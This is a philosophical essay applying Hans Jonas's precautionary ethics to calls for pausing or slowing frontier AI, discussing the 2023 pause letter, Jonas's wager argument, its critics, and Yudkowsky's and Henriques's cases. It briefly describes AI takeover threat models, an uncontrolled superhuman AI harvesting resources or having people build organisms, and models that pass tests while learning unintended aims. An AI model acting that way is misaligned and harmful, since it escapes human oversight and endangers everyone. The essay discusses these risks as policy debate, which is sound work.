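# Hans Jonas's precautionary argument and the case for pausing or slowing frontier AI

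## What is the argument, and where do the pause letter and Hans Jonas come in?

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-American philosopher who argued that nobody may stake the existence of humanity, or what makes human life human, on the outcome of a technical venture. He worked this out in the 1970s, with nuclear weapons, environmental damage and genetic engineering in mind. In March 2023 an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A few writers have since brought the two together and used Jonas's reasoning to support a halt or a slowdown in AI development. Put as briefly as possible, the combined argument runs:

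1. Frontier AI might end human life, or deform it beyond recognition.
2. Nobody could undo such a loss.
3. Nobody may stake humanity's existence for the sake of a gain, however large.
4. So the development of frontier AI must stop, or slow down, until its developers have excluded the danger.

The argument depends heavily on the word "might", because its four lines include no probability. People usually argue for caution by multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability and comparing the result with the expected benefits. If line 3 is right, however, even a small chance of the disaster is enough to forbid the venture, no matter how large the benefits. This makes the argument powerful, but it also causes most of its problems, since a great many things might end humanity in some sense of "might".

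Line 3 comes from Jonas, and line 2 more or less does too. Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, counted irreversibility among the features that distinguish modern technology from older technology. Line 1 comes from people who study AI, and line 4 resembles the demand of the 2023 letter, although the letter is much milder. "Stop, or slow down" also obscures a disagreement, because if nobody may stake humanity's existence at all, it is not obvious why slowing down would make doing so permissible.

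### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. In a training run, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the data well; the first and usually the largest stage is pretraining. The frontier moves as systems improve, so anyone who wants to restrict it has to choose a threshold. The pause letter set it at GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had announced that same month. A bill now before the US House of Representatives, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, sets it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, a number that an official would adjust every year. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break, would reach 10²⁵ in just under twelve days.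 Both thresholds use a system's power, or the computing that went into it, as a stand-in for danger.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The second half of the definition matters because line 1 covers deforming human life as well as ending it. It would count, for example, if people survived but machines had permanently taken every important decision out of their hands. Discussions of how AI could do such damage tend to focus on misuse and loss of control, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names both: somebody could use a model to build a biological weapon, for instance, or the developers could lose control of the model itself. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) Loss of control is most worrying with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human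 cognitive abilities across most fields.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations nobody foresaw during training. It is hard because developers do not specify a model's aims directly. They reward behaviour that looks right, and a model that behaves well in tests may have learned something other than what they wanted. Solving alignment would not remove all the danger, because a model that does exactly what its user asks can help a user who asks for a weapon. OpenAI has also warned that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

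A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to specified AI development, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The 2023 letter set a minimum time. The House bill would stop work on the systems it covers until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. A slowdown, or pacing, is a deliberate reduction in speed without a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for one in September 2026 and added that "Progress will still seem fast".

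In practice, pauses and slowdowns overlap. When Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called this a delay, while StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. Both descriptions are fair, since one training run waits while AI development as a whole continues a little more slowly. The distinction still matters for the argument because a pause with conditions puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show that they have met the conditions before they continue. A slowdown without conditions gives safety researchers more time, but development continues whether or not that time is enough.

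### The letter of March 2023

The letter calls on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and if the labs cannot arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter seeks a retreat from the race towards ever larger models that not even their makers can understand, predict or reliably control, rather than a halt to AI development in general. Developers could use the time to make existing systems safer and easier to interpret.

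The letter also set out work for the six months. Labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that echoes criminal law. Developers were also to work with policymakers on new regulators, ways of tracking large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. That is a lot to do in half a year, and Wired's report on the letter, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quotes one engineer who signed it as saying he did not know whether six months was enough "by any stretch".

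The demand rests on a general test. Developers should build powerful AI systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of the potential effects. As in line 4, the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead. But the test is weaker than the argument because it permits manageable risks, whereas line 4 requires developers to exclude the danger. The letter's standard also rises with the size of the potential effects, while line 3 has no such scale.

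The letter's reasons were also broader. Its first two questions are whether machines should flood people's information channels with propaganda and whether companies should automate all jobs away. Its last two are whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The last two belong to line 1, while the first two would be reasons for restraint even if nobody thought that AI could end human life. The letter ends with the hopeful prospect of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the benefits of the systems they already have.

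Jonas's name does not appear in the letter or its five notes. The notes cite works including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and a paper by Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, alongside research on the social harms of present-day language models. The letter's examples of technologies on which society has "hit pause" are human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research and eugenics. There is some overlap here with Jonas, since genetic intervention in human beings was one of his main worries. The letter's argument therefore resembles his at certain points, but calling it Jonasian is an interpretation.

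By 5 May 2023 the Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people accepted anything like the four lines. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, signed but told Wired that existential dangers did not personally concern him. He wanted people to get some experience of how the current models could be used and misused before companies raced to build the next one. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, did appeal to a threat to humanity. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked the organisers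 to remove his name a day after he signed, while scientists were arguing about which demands to make. Some people in the industry disliked the emphasis on long-term risks when ChatGPT already posed dangers.

The laboratories did not pause. Microsoft and Google did not respond to Wired's requests for comment. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that the company had spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 after training it, and that it was not currently training GPT-5. (The text that Wired quoted had assumed that it was, but the Institute's later copy omits GPT-5.) Wired also noted that the letter called for a verifiable pause without suggesting how anyone might verify it. No government imposed a moratorium either, and in August 2026 Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there were still no formal agreements to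 pause or slow down.

### Hans Jonas and his book

Jonas came from a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach, Germany. His teachers included Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann. In 1928 he completed a doctorate under Heidegger at Marburg on Gnosticism, a family of religious movements in late antiquity. He left Germany for England in 1933 and moved to Palestine the next year. He had promised to return only as a soldier in a victorious army, and did so with the Jewish Brigade of the British Army. In his home town he learned that the Nazis had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. He took part in the Arab–Israeli war of 1948, moved to Canada in 1950 and to New York in 1955, and taught at the New School for Social Research until 1976. His main subjects were first Gnosticism, then the philosophy of biology, and finally ethics.

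Jonas's main work on ethics, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, came out in 1979, followed in 1984 by the English edition, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he translated with David Herr. Its best-known sentence is a new moral imperative that people must act so that the effects of their action are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The publisher's description lists nuclear war, ecological ravage and genetic engineering as the technologies the book addresses. A section of the first chapter deals with human beings as an object of technology, which an essay of the same title as the book in the journal Philosophia (2017) explains as techniques for extending life, controlling behaviour and manipulating genes. None of the chapter or section headings concerns computers. Applying Jonas's argument to AI therefore extends it, but he left room for this. His summary of the project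 in *The concept of responsibility* (1981) has as its major premise that technological power, which he expected to go on rising, had changed the nature and scope of human action, and he did not tie this premise to any particular machine. The book's second chapter matters most for a pause, with its sections on the bad prognosis and on the element of wager in human action.

### The question in late 2026

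By the end of 2026 the people running the leading AI companies were arguing in public about how fast to go. On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei proposed legislation to slow the frontier down but called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes. On the same day, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI declared that it would sooner give up superintelligence than give up human control over the future to get it, a position close to line 3. A day later, Lifland (2026) replied to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Representative Greg Casar, who sponsors the House bill, told Amodei that "Laws are better" than blog posts,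 as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The bill and its Senate counterpart had got no further than committee, but Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In his essay, Amodei also directly challenges anyone who reasons as Jonas did. He thinks it fundamentally wrong to picture building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build it, and the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. Amodei treats the remaining risk as a reason to go carefully, whereas under line 3 nobody has the right to take it.

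## Why did Jonas hold that humanity's existence may never be wagered?

Jonas gave two kinds of reason. One is an argument about gambling with things that belong to other people, and much of it could persuade somebody with no interest in philosophy. The other is a theory of purpose and value in nature. Jonas thought the gambling argument needed this theory, but even sympathetic readers have found it hard to accept. How the two fit together matters because line 3 applies even to small risks.

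### The imperative and the quarrel with Kant

In 1973 Jonas named three assumptions he found in all earlier ethics: that the human condition was fixed, that people could easily work out what was good for them, and that human action did not reach very far. Jonas (1995), in *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of his 1979 book, illustrates them with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which people plough the earth and cross the sea year after year without harming either. Nobody in such a world needs to ask whether there will still be people in a thousand years. Modern technology changed this. Theis (2019) reports in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung* that Jonas concluded that the presence of human beings in the world, once the starting point for every idea of obligation, had become something people were obliged to preserve.

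Jonas worded the new imperative in four ways. In the best-known version, the effects of our actions must be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. In the negative version, those effects must not destroy the future possibility of such life. He also wrote that people must not endanger the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely, and that anyone making a choice now should include the future integrity of humankind among the objects of their will. The words "genuine" and "integrity" extend the rule beyond bare survival. "Endanger" matters even more because it makes the rule cover risks as well as harms, an extension Jonas tries to justify with the wager argument.

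Immanuel Kant asked individuals to act only on principles that they could will as a law for everybody. Borrowing money on a false promise fails this test, because if everybody did it, nobody would believe such promises. Jonas objected that a generation could pass the test and still ruin its successors. It can want its own happiness without contradicting itself, even if that makes its successors miserable or prevents them from existing. He added that sacrificing future people for living ones is logically no worse than the reverse, and that the only difference is that the series of generations stops in the first case. A rule about consistency within the series cannot settle whether the series should continue. He even allowed that someone might consistently prefer a short period of intense fulfilment to endless mediocrity.

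Jonas also thought Kant's test was too private. An individual applying it imagines what would happen if everybody acted the same way, and nobody expects that everybody will. But when a whole society adopts a technology, the effects do spread to everybody, so Jonas meant his imperative more for public policy than for private conduct.

The French philosopher Bernard Sève thinks this misreads Kant. Sève (1990) points out in *Hans Jonas et l'éthique de la responsabilité* that if immorality were the same as logical contradiction, nobody could ever will anything immoral. A Kantian can agree that the end of humanity is thinkable and still deny that anyone can fully will it. Sève suggests basing a duty to the future on two of Kant's own examples, the ban on suicide and the duty to help others, or on Kant's rule that people must treat the humanity in every person as an end. The rule would then have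 to cover everyone who will ever live, and he grants that hardly anybody before Jonas would have thought of extending it that far.

This reply works well for people who will exist, since the living must not wreck the world those people will inherit. It works less well for the question of whether anyone should exist at all, because if nobody is born, there is nobody the last generation has failed to help. Jonas overstated his case against Kant, but he was right that Kant's ethics has a gap here.

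### Fear as a way of finding out

The imperative assumes that people can tell which effects would be destructive, which is hard when the effects are several generations away. Jonas therefore said people have a duty to seek knowledge on the same scale as their power to act. Nobody can fully fulfill this duty, and Sève reads Jonas as adding a duty to admit what they still don't know.

Nobody has lived through the end of humanity, or the loss of whatever makes life human, so people have no precedent to consult, but they can imagine these outcomes. Jonas held that before deciding anything about a technology, people have a duty to picture its distant effects. He added a duty to let that picture move them, because the fate of strangers in three hundred years does not frighten people the way a danger to their own children does. Sève remarks that without the feeling, the exercise would become science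 fiction.

Jonas called this method a heuristics of fear, a way for people to find out what they value. In the preface, he writes that only the foreseen distortion of human beings gives us the concept of the human being that we have to protect. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes the underlying idea from the English edition: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Suppose a government could keep its whole population content with a drug. Most people would recoil before they could say what was wrong with it. If they then asked themselves why, they might realize something they had never put into words, for instance that they want their feelings to depend on how their lives are going. Sève compares this to the way a single counterexample can refute a general claim that no number of favourable cases could prove.

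The fear Jonas had in mind is deliberate, and it is felt for other people, most of them unborn. It has little to do with panic, which people do not choose and usually feel for themselves. Sève contrasts Jonas's kind of fear with the fear in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy, where people submit to a common authority because each is afraid for his own life.

The method has a limit. Fear of a possibility may show people what they care about, but it does not show that the possibility is likely. Jonas knew this, and his section titles describe knowledge of the merely possible as sufficient for finding principles but apparently useless for applying them in politics. It seems useless there because anybody can answer an imagined disaster with an imagined benefit. Sève adds two practical weaknesses. People resist believing what they find unbearable, even when they know it is true, and a fear they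 have deliberately worked up moves them less once they remember that they did so.

Jonas also defended those who raise the alarm. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, and he thought it the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards because things did not turn out so badly. He was right that a warning will look mistaken if people heed it. But a warning that really was mistaken will look the same, so the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the alarmists were right.

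### Why the bad prognosis counts for more

Jonas treated the uncertainty of all predictions about a technology's distant effects as the ground for a new rule, not as a reason to assume that the predictions cancel out and go by what is known. He wrote that, put crudely, people must listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation (quoted in Gabriel, 2018, *Hans Jonas*, a sheet of extracts for students at the University of Vienna).

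This is a rule about how to decide, and people can follow it without believing that the disaster is likely, or even more likely than the benefit. Sève notes that Jonas compared himself here with René Descartes, who treated everything doubtful as false in his search for certainty. Jonas likewise treated whatever might dehumanise people as though it certainly would. The comparison is a little too kind to Jonas, because Descartes could doubt that the fire in front of him existed and still warm his hands, whereas a society that treats a possible disaster as certain gives up whatever benefits the technology would have brought.

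One of Jonas's reasons for the rule concerns the odds in large gambles. Evolution, he argued, proceeds by small steps and never stakes everything at once, so it can survive countless errors of detail while slowly selecting the few small successes. Modern technology compresses those many small steps into a few colossal ones and loses the safety of slow trial and error.

A gambler's risk of ruin depends on how much he stakes at each step as well as on the odds. Suppose each bet has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If he stakes everything he has ten times in a row, a single loss ruins him, and he has only about a 35 per cent chance of ending up with any money. If he stakes one per cent of his money each time, he can lose all ten bets and still have about 90 per cent of it.

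Jonas also thought that technology, once launched, gathers a momentum that its makers do not control. People can control each device, but in Sève's account they cannot control the growth of the whole, because they repair the damage from one technology with another that does its own damage. Jonas distinguished people's power over nature from the momentum of technology, which they do not control, and from the power over that momentum, which they would now have to acquire. This is a reason to doubt good prognoses in particular, since optimists usually assume that people will correct the course if something goes wrong. Jonas had three objections to the belief that technology will always solve the problems it creates: the fix may be incomplete, it will probably create new problems, and there is no reason to expect a fix every time.

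The claim about momentum is doubtful as a general law. Sève himself remarks that people hold convictions on this subject that resist doubt, but cannot support them with decisive arguments. The pause letter lists technologies that societies have halted, including human cloning, so the momentum is not always irresistible. But Jonas needed only the weaker claim that nobody can count on stopping later, and this seems right.

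His remaining reason is the value of what already exists. He called the subject of evolution, the human being it has produced, sacrosanct. In Sève's paraphrase, nature or chance has brought about an extremely complex and balanced system, and it would be arrogant and imprudent to tinker with it. One could add that anyone who tries to improve human nature must rely on judgement that human nature supplied and that the improvement might damage.

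This is probably the weakest of the three. Evolution may never have put life as a whole at risk, but most species have gone extinct. Sève also observes that chance produces unbearable suffering as well as novelty, and that people accept medical intervention to stop parents passing on a grave disease. He finds nothing in Jonas's ethics that distinguishes permissible repair from impermissible tinkering.

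### The wager, step by step

Every action is to some extent a bet, because nobody controls all its consequences. Jonas began by asking whether people may stake the interests of others as well as their own. Drivers, employers and parents do so every day, usually without asking the people affected. Forbidding this would mean forbidding action itself, so Jonas permitted it within limits.

A wager on other people's behalf goes too far when it stakes everything they have, above all their lives. A trustee may invest a client's savings in shares and lose some of the money, but he may not bet the client's house, savings and pension on a single horse, even at excellent odds and even if he means to hand over the winnings. The property isn't his, and if the horse loses, the client has nothing left to recover with.

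Jonas did recognise an exception. A statesman may stake everything his fellow citizens have on a war the country might not survive if the alternative is slavery or extermination. Sève quotes the asymmetry on which this rests, that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. According to the passage that Gabriel reproduces, staking all of other people's interests can sometimes be justified, but only in their own interest and only to avert the greatest evil, never to bring about the greatest good.

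Jonas concluded that improvement never justifies risking everything. In the same passage, he wrote that people undertake the great ventures of technology to keep improving on what they have already achieved, and at their most ambitious to create an earthly paradise, rather than to save what exists or relieve what is unbearable. Sève summarises Jonas's target as risks taken only to improve an already comfortable existence.

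Jonas also held that humanity has no right to suicide, so even if every living person agreed to risk or end humanity's existence, their consent would not justify it. In his example, Achilles could choose a short and glorious life over a long and obscure one because the life was his own, though Jonas notes that Achilles also counted on posterity to tell of his deeds. A generation that made a similar choice would be disposing of more than its own life. It may not choose the non-existence of later generations for its own sake, or even risk it. In an essay on genetic engineering, which Sève quotes, Jonas concluded that people must rule out in advance any technical risk in which humanity's existence is "even remotely" at stake.

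The argument therefore arrives at line 3, with humanity's essence protected as strictly as its existence.

Jonas's ban on wagering humanity's existence must rest on limits to what anyone has the right to stake, because he rejected the reasoning behind Blaise Pascal's wager. Pascal held that it makes sense to give up earthly pleasures for even a chance of infinite happiness. Jonas objected in his first chapter that the finite and the infinite have no common measure, so nobody can sensibly weigh one against the other. He could therefore hardly have argued that humanity is infinitely valuable and so outweighs every finite gain.

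The exception is hard to apply because the line between averting an evil and gaining a good is unclear. People who want to cure a disease or end hunger can say that they are relieving something unbearable. Jonas's wording allows this, since he denied only that the great ventures of technology actually have such aims.

It is also uncertain whether the exception covers humanity as a whole. The order of the chapter suggests that it does not, because the sections on suicide and the existence of "man" follow the exception. Sève also presents the final ban as unconditional. On that reading, a statesman may risk his nation but never the species. This is consistent as long as some course of action is safe. If every course carried some chance of ending humanity, the ban would rule them all out and would not help anyone choose between them.

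### Why should there be human beings at all?

Jonas's argument depends most on the ban on collective suicide. The ban cannot be justified as preventing a wrong to future people, because people who never come to exist cannot be wronged, and Jonas agreed that what does not exist has no claim to exist. In his first chapter he took the duty as an axiom and said that it was hard to justify in theory, perhaps impossible without religion. He then tried to justify it.

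Jonas held that people are responsible for the idea of the human being, meaning that creatures of this kind should continue to exist, but that they don't owe it to particular future individuals to bring them into being. Franzini Tibaldeo quotes the central passage, in which Jonas puts humanity's continued existence before everything else, whether or not people have deserved it so far or are likely to deserve it later. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can be responsible for anything, so responsibility would disappear if they did. Jonas concluded that people's first responsibility is to keep responsibility possible in the world.

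Jonas still had to explain why it is good that responsibility, or anything else, should exist. In Theis's account, he took Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's question of why there is something rather than nothing and asked instead whether there ought to be something rather than nothing. To say that a thing ought to exist is to say that its existence has value, so Jonas needed a theory on which value does not depend on what people happen to want.

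Jonas looked for a basis for value in purposes. A hammer is for hammering, and that purpose makes some hammers better than others, whatever anyone's taste. The hammer's purpose lies in the people who make and use it, whereas a law court stops being a court unless its own members act from its purpose. Among living things, someone who walks to a friend's house has a purpose of their own. A cat stalking a mouse probably has no plan in mind, but it feels a lack, and its behaviour is directed at ending that lack. Jonas then turned to digestion and other processes that involve no awareness, and argued that purpose is at work throughout living nature. He concluded that if there are purposes in nature, there are values in nature too.

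In the last stage of his argument, Jonas held that a world in which beings have purposes is better than one in which nothing matters to anything. He called the capacity to have purposes a good in itself and, in words that Franzini Tibaldeo quotes, called being "absolutely" better than nonbeing. Human beings can recognise this and act on it, so the duty falls to them.

Jonas also thought there was a case where one could see a duty directly in a fact. A newborn child is helpless, and anyone who sees and understands this knows that somebody has to look after it. Sève stresses that Jonas meant this literally. In his view, the child's existence would contain the obligation even if parents had no instinct to help.

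### The critics of the grounding

The obvious objection is that Jonas derives an ought from an is. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Jonas listed the belief that no ought can be derived from an is among the "dogmas" of modern thought, along with the belief that there are no metaphysical truths. He thought that scientists leave purposes and values out of their descriptions of nature as a matter of method, and that the method's success does not prove nature has none.

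That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks physics has refuted the existence of purposes. It does not answer Hume, because even if nature is full of purposes, somebody still has to show that people ought to respect them. People exterminate one species of fly by the million, rightly in Sève's view, although its larvae have purposes in Jonas's sense. Jonas himself conceded, in the title of his third chapter's last section, that nobody had yet demonstrated a duty to affirm "the verdict of nature". In the fourth chapter he tried to fill this gap by claiming that purposiveness is good in itself. He called this claim an axiom, so he may have avoided deriving an ought from an is, but only by assuming the ought as a premise.

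Sève makes the same complaint about the grounding as a whole. Jonas admitted that his metaphysics of life was reasonable and probable but not certain, which is an awkward basis for an unconditional command. He treated the goodness of purpose as an axiom that readers must find intuitive, and the duty to the newborn as immediately evident to those willing to see it. He even allowed that blind chance may have brought humanity into existence, which makes it hard to find the command in nature. Sève concludes that the whole grounding rests on intuition, and he fears that an unconvincing proof will weaken a principle that people might otherwise have accepted.

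Readers also disagree about whether the grounding is religious. The publisher describes *The Imperative of Responsibility* as presenting an ethics grounded in metaphysics rather than religion. Theis calls the grounding metaphysical and implicitly theological, and considers this the most problematic side of the work. He cites a 1961 essay in which Jonas described human beings as mortal trustees of an immortal, divine cause. Jonas's own hesitation supports Theis, at least partly. Besides his remark about religion in the first chapter, Jonas asked whether an ethics could restrain the powers people now have without restoring the category of the sacred.

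Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017), a German philosopher and one of the founders of discourse ethics, tried to do without any doctrine about nature. As Böhler (2019) describes his approach in *Was gilt?*, anyone who argues seriously has already accepted certain obligations, such as being truthful and considering every relevant objection, and even a sceptic who argues against these obligations relies on them. Apel derived from this the principle that people may act only in ways that all possible participants in a discussion would agree to under ideal conditions. If this works, there is no step from is to ought, because the sceptic has already accepted the obligations by joining the argument.

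Böhler, a pupil of Apel's and a member of the Hans Jonas Centre in Berlin, recasts the imperative accordingly. In his version, people must preserve the possibility of life on earth that is capable of responsibility. He cites Jonas as admitting that his theory of value was a "metaphysical belief" which only justified an option, and that something more was needed. But Böhler is not satisfied with Apel either. In a discussion with Jonas, Apel refused to derive any concrete limit for genetic engineering and said that discourse ethics offered only the formal norm that people should settle all conflicts by argument. That norm gives little help in deciding whether a particular risk is permissible.

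Apel's approach also faces the objection Jonas made to Kant. Rules for how participants in a discussion must treat one another do not obviously settle whether there must always be participants. Defenders can reply that anyone who claims something is true or right submits the claim to an open-ended community for testing, and so cannot consistently wish to abolish that community. Sève makes a similar point on Kant's behalf, that a moral will must will the continued existence of moral beings, and he thinks Jonas makes the same argument while denying any kinship with Kant. Jonas's statement about the possibility of responsibility does look very much like this argument.

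This argument seems to prove too little. A firefighter has a duty to put out fires and could not fulfill it in a world without them, but this gives her no reason to want fires. People can likewise have responsibilities for as long as they exist without having a responsibility to keep responsible beings in existence. The stronger conclusion requires the further premise that the existence of such beings is good, which is the kind of claim about value that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

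### The wager without the metaphysics

Sève finds Jonas's imperatives very convincing but his metaphysics of nature fragile, and suggests that one might keep the imperatives and drop the attempt to give them an ultimate foundation. Jonas would have refused, but much of the wager argument holds without that foundation.

The rule against staking everything that other people have for the sake of an improvement requires only the ordinary conviction that people's lives are theirs and that others may not gamble them away, not a theory of purpose in nature. A disaster that suddenly ended humanity would kill everyone alive, very few of whom would have agreed to the risk, so the objection to risking it doesn't depend on settling what people owe to the unborn. Sève also sees a precedent in the familiar offence of failing to help a person in danger. Ordinary morality already includes duties that arise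 from having the power to help, and he suggests describing the new responsibility as a duty not to abandon a possible humanity endangered through our own fault.

The ban on collective suicide is harder to defend. If everyone alive freely agreed to have no children, they would not be gambling with anybody's life, so the objection would have to be that there ought to be human beings. Many people believe this without argument, as Jonas did when he took it as an axiom. They are entitled to, but they cannot expect to persuade someone who does not. The protection of humanity's essence is hard to defend for a similar reason. The heuristics of fear can help people discover which features of human life they would hate to lose, but cannot show that a later generation with different fears would be wrong to give those features up.

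Without Jonas's metaphysics, the strictness of his rule is the hardest part to defend. Sève observes that most people would readily accept the content of the imperative, and that its surprising consequences come from its being categorical. Ordinary morality forbids gambling with other people's lives, but it allows some very small risks. Drivers impose a small risk of death on pedestrians, and hardly anyone thinks that this is always wrong. One can reply that after a pedestrian's death, however terrible, other people can learn from it and change the speed limit, whereas the loss of humanity would be total and final. That is a strong reason to tolerate far less risk, but not a reason to tolerate none. Somebody who accepts the wager argument and leaves the metaphysics aside can agree with Jonas that nobody may stake everyone's life for the sake of progress, but will still want to know how likely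 the loss is.

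## Who has used Jonas to argue for pausing AI, and how?

The Brazilian philosopher Fernando Monegalha Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção* ("Between Destruction and Redemption"), argues that people can call for a halt to AI without first settling how likely the loss is. This is the fullest known case for a pause based on Jonas's ideas. Henriques takes his account of the danger from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years, and his rule for dealing with it from Jonas. He adds his own argument about which mistake would be worse. Other writers have applied Jonas's ideas to AI but called for much less than a halt.

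### Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and works on alignment. In March 2023 he explained in TIME why he had not signed that month's open letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter discussed AI that competes with human intelligence, but he was worried about AI that exceeds it and thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing.

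Yudkowsky expected that anyone who built a superhuman AI under conditions like those of 2023 would most likely kill everybody on Earth. Developers do not know how to make a system care about human beings, or about sentient life in general, and a system that doesn't care would use whatever was useful to it, including the atoms in people's bodies, even if it didn't hate anyone. An AI with an internet connection could also act outside computers by getting people to build organisms for it, since laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them. He compared the resulting conflict to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first.

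Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would make little difference. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could well take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI to learn from it. He also wrote that many researchers expect a catastrophe but carry on because each believes the others would continue if he or she resigned.

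Yudkowsky therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of graphics chips on which developers train their models and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms become more efficient. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes, so two days later he clarified that he had meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal.

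Yudkowsky does not mention Jonas, but parts of his TIME article resemble Jonas's arguments. Jonas worried that modern technology takes steps too large to correct, which is close to Yudkowsky's point that if the first try fails, we won't be able to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky also ends with the children who "did not choose this", and Jonas likewise objects to gambling with other people's lives.

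But Yudkowsky does not need Jonas's rule for uncertain dangers, because he hardly regards this danger as uncertain. Anyone who shares his forecast will want to stop under almost any theory of how to make decisions. The rule matters to people who do not share his forecast but cannot dismiss it.

### How Henriques defends him

Henriques writes as one of these people. He says openly that he lacks the competence to defend Yudkowsky on technical grounds. He cites a 2022 survey in which AI experts estimated the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power as the result. The median answer was 10 per cent. That is a long way from Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but Henriques relies on neither figure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

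1. AI that surpasses human intelligence could destroy humanity. (This comes from Yudkowsky.)
2. When people decide about a technology with such effects, the bad prognosis takes precedence over the good one. (This comes from Jonas.)
3. A merely possible destruction of humanity is therefore reason enough to pause. (Henriques draws this conclusion from Jonas's rule.)
4. Wrongly going ahead would cost everything, while wrongly pausing would cost only a delay. (Henriques adds this himself.)
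5. The critics of AI therefore have the better argument, and development should wait until there is enough data to rule out the bad prognoses.

Henriques approaches the rule about prognoses through Jonas's disagreement with Kant, and adds his own example. The principle "There must be economic growth" seems reasonable for everyone alive today to adopt, but the resulting growth may cause grave ecological damage for later generations. Henriques therefore argues that people need a principle that also covers the future, and he adopts Jonas's imperative.

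He leaves out the metaphysics on which Jonas tried to base the imperative. He notes that somebody might ask, like Groucho Marx, what future generations have ever done for us, and he answers that the imperative is convincing even as an axiom. Anyone who has brought up a child or looked after a younger sibling knows concern for the next generation from experience, and he thinks it should naturally extend to more distant generations. He finds the same concern in Yudkowsky, who quotes an email from his partner about a little girl's first lost tooth and fears that the girl will not live to grow up.

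Jonas doubted that the concern extends so easily to people not yet born. That disagreement would matter a great deal for nuclear waste, but it matters less for the disaster Yudkowsky fears, because many of the children it would kill have already been born.

Henriques then turns two of Jonas's duties, to imagine a technology's distant effects and to fear the bad ones, into a procedure for deciding whether to allow the technology. He complains that the Brazilian edition of Jonas's book translates this fear as *medo*, which he thinks suggests a paralysing condition. He prefers *temor*, an active state of mind that protects people from groundless hope and the fatal mistakes it could cause. His choice fits Jonas's account of fear as something people take on deliberately.

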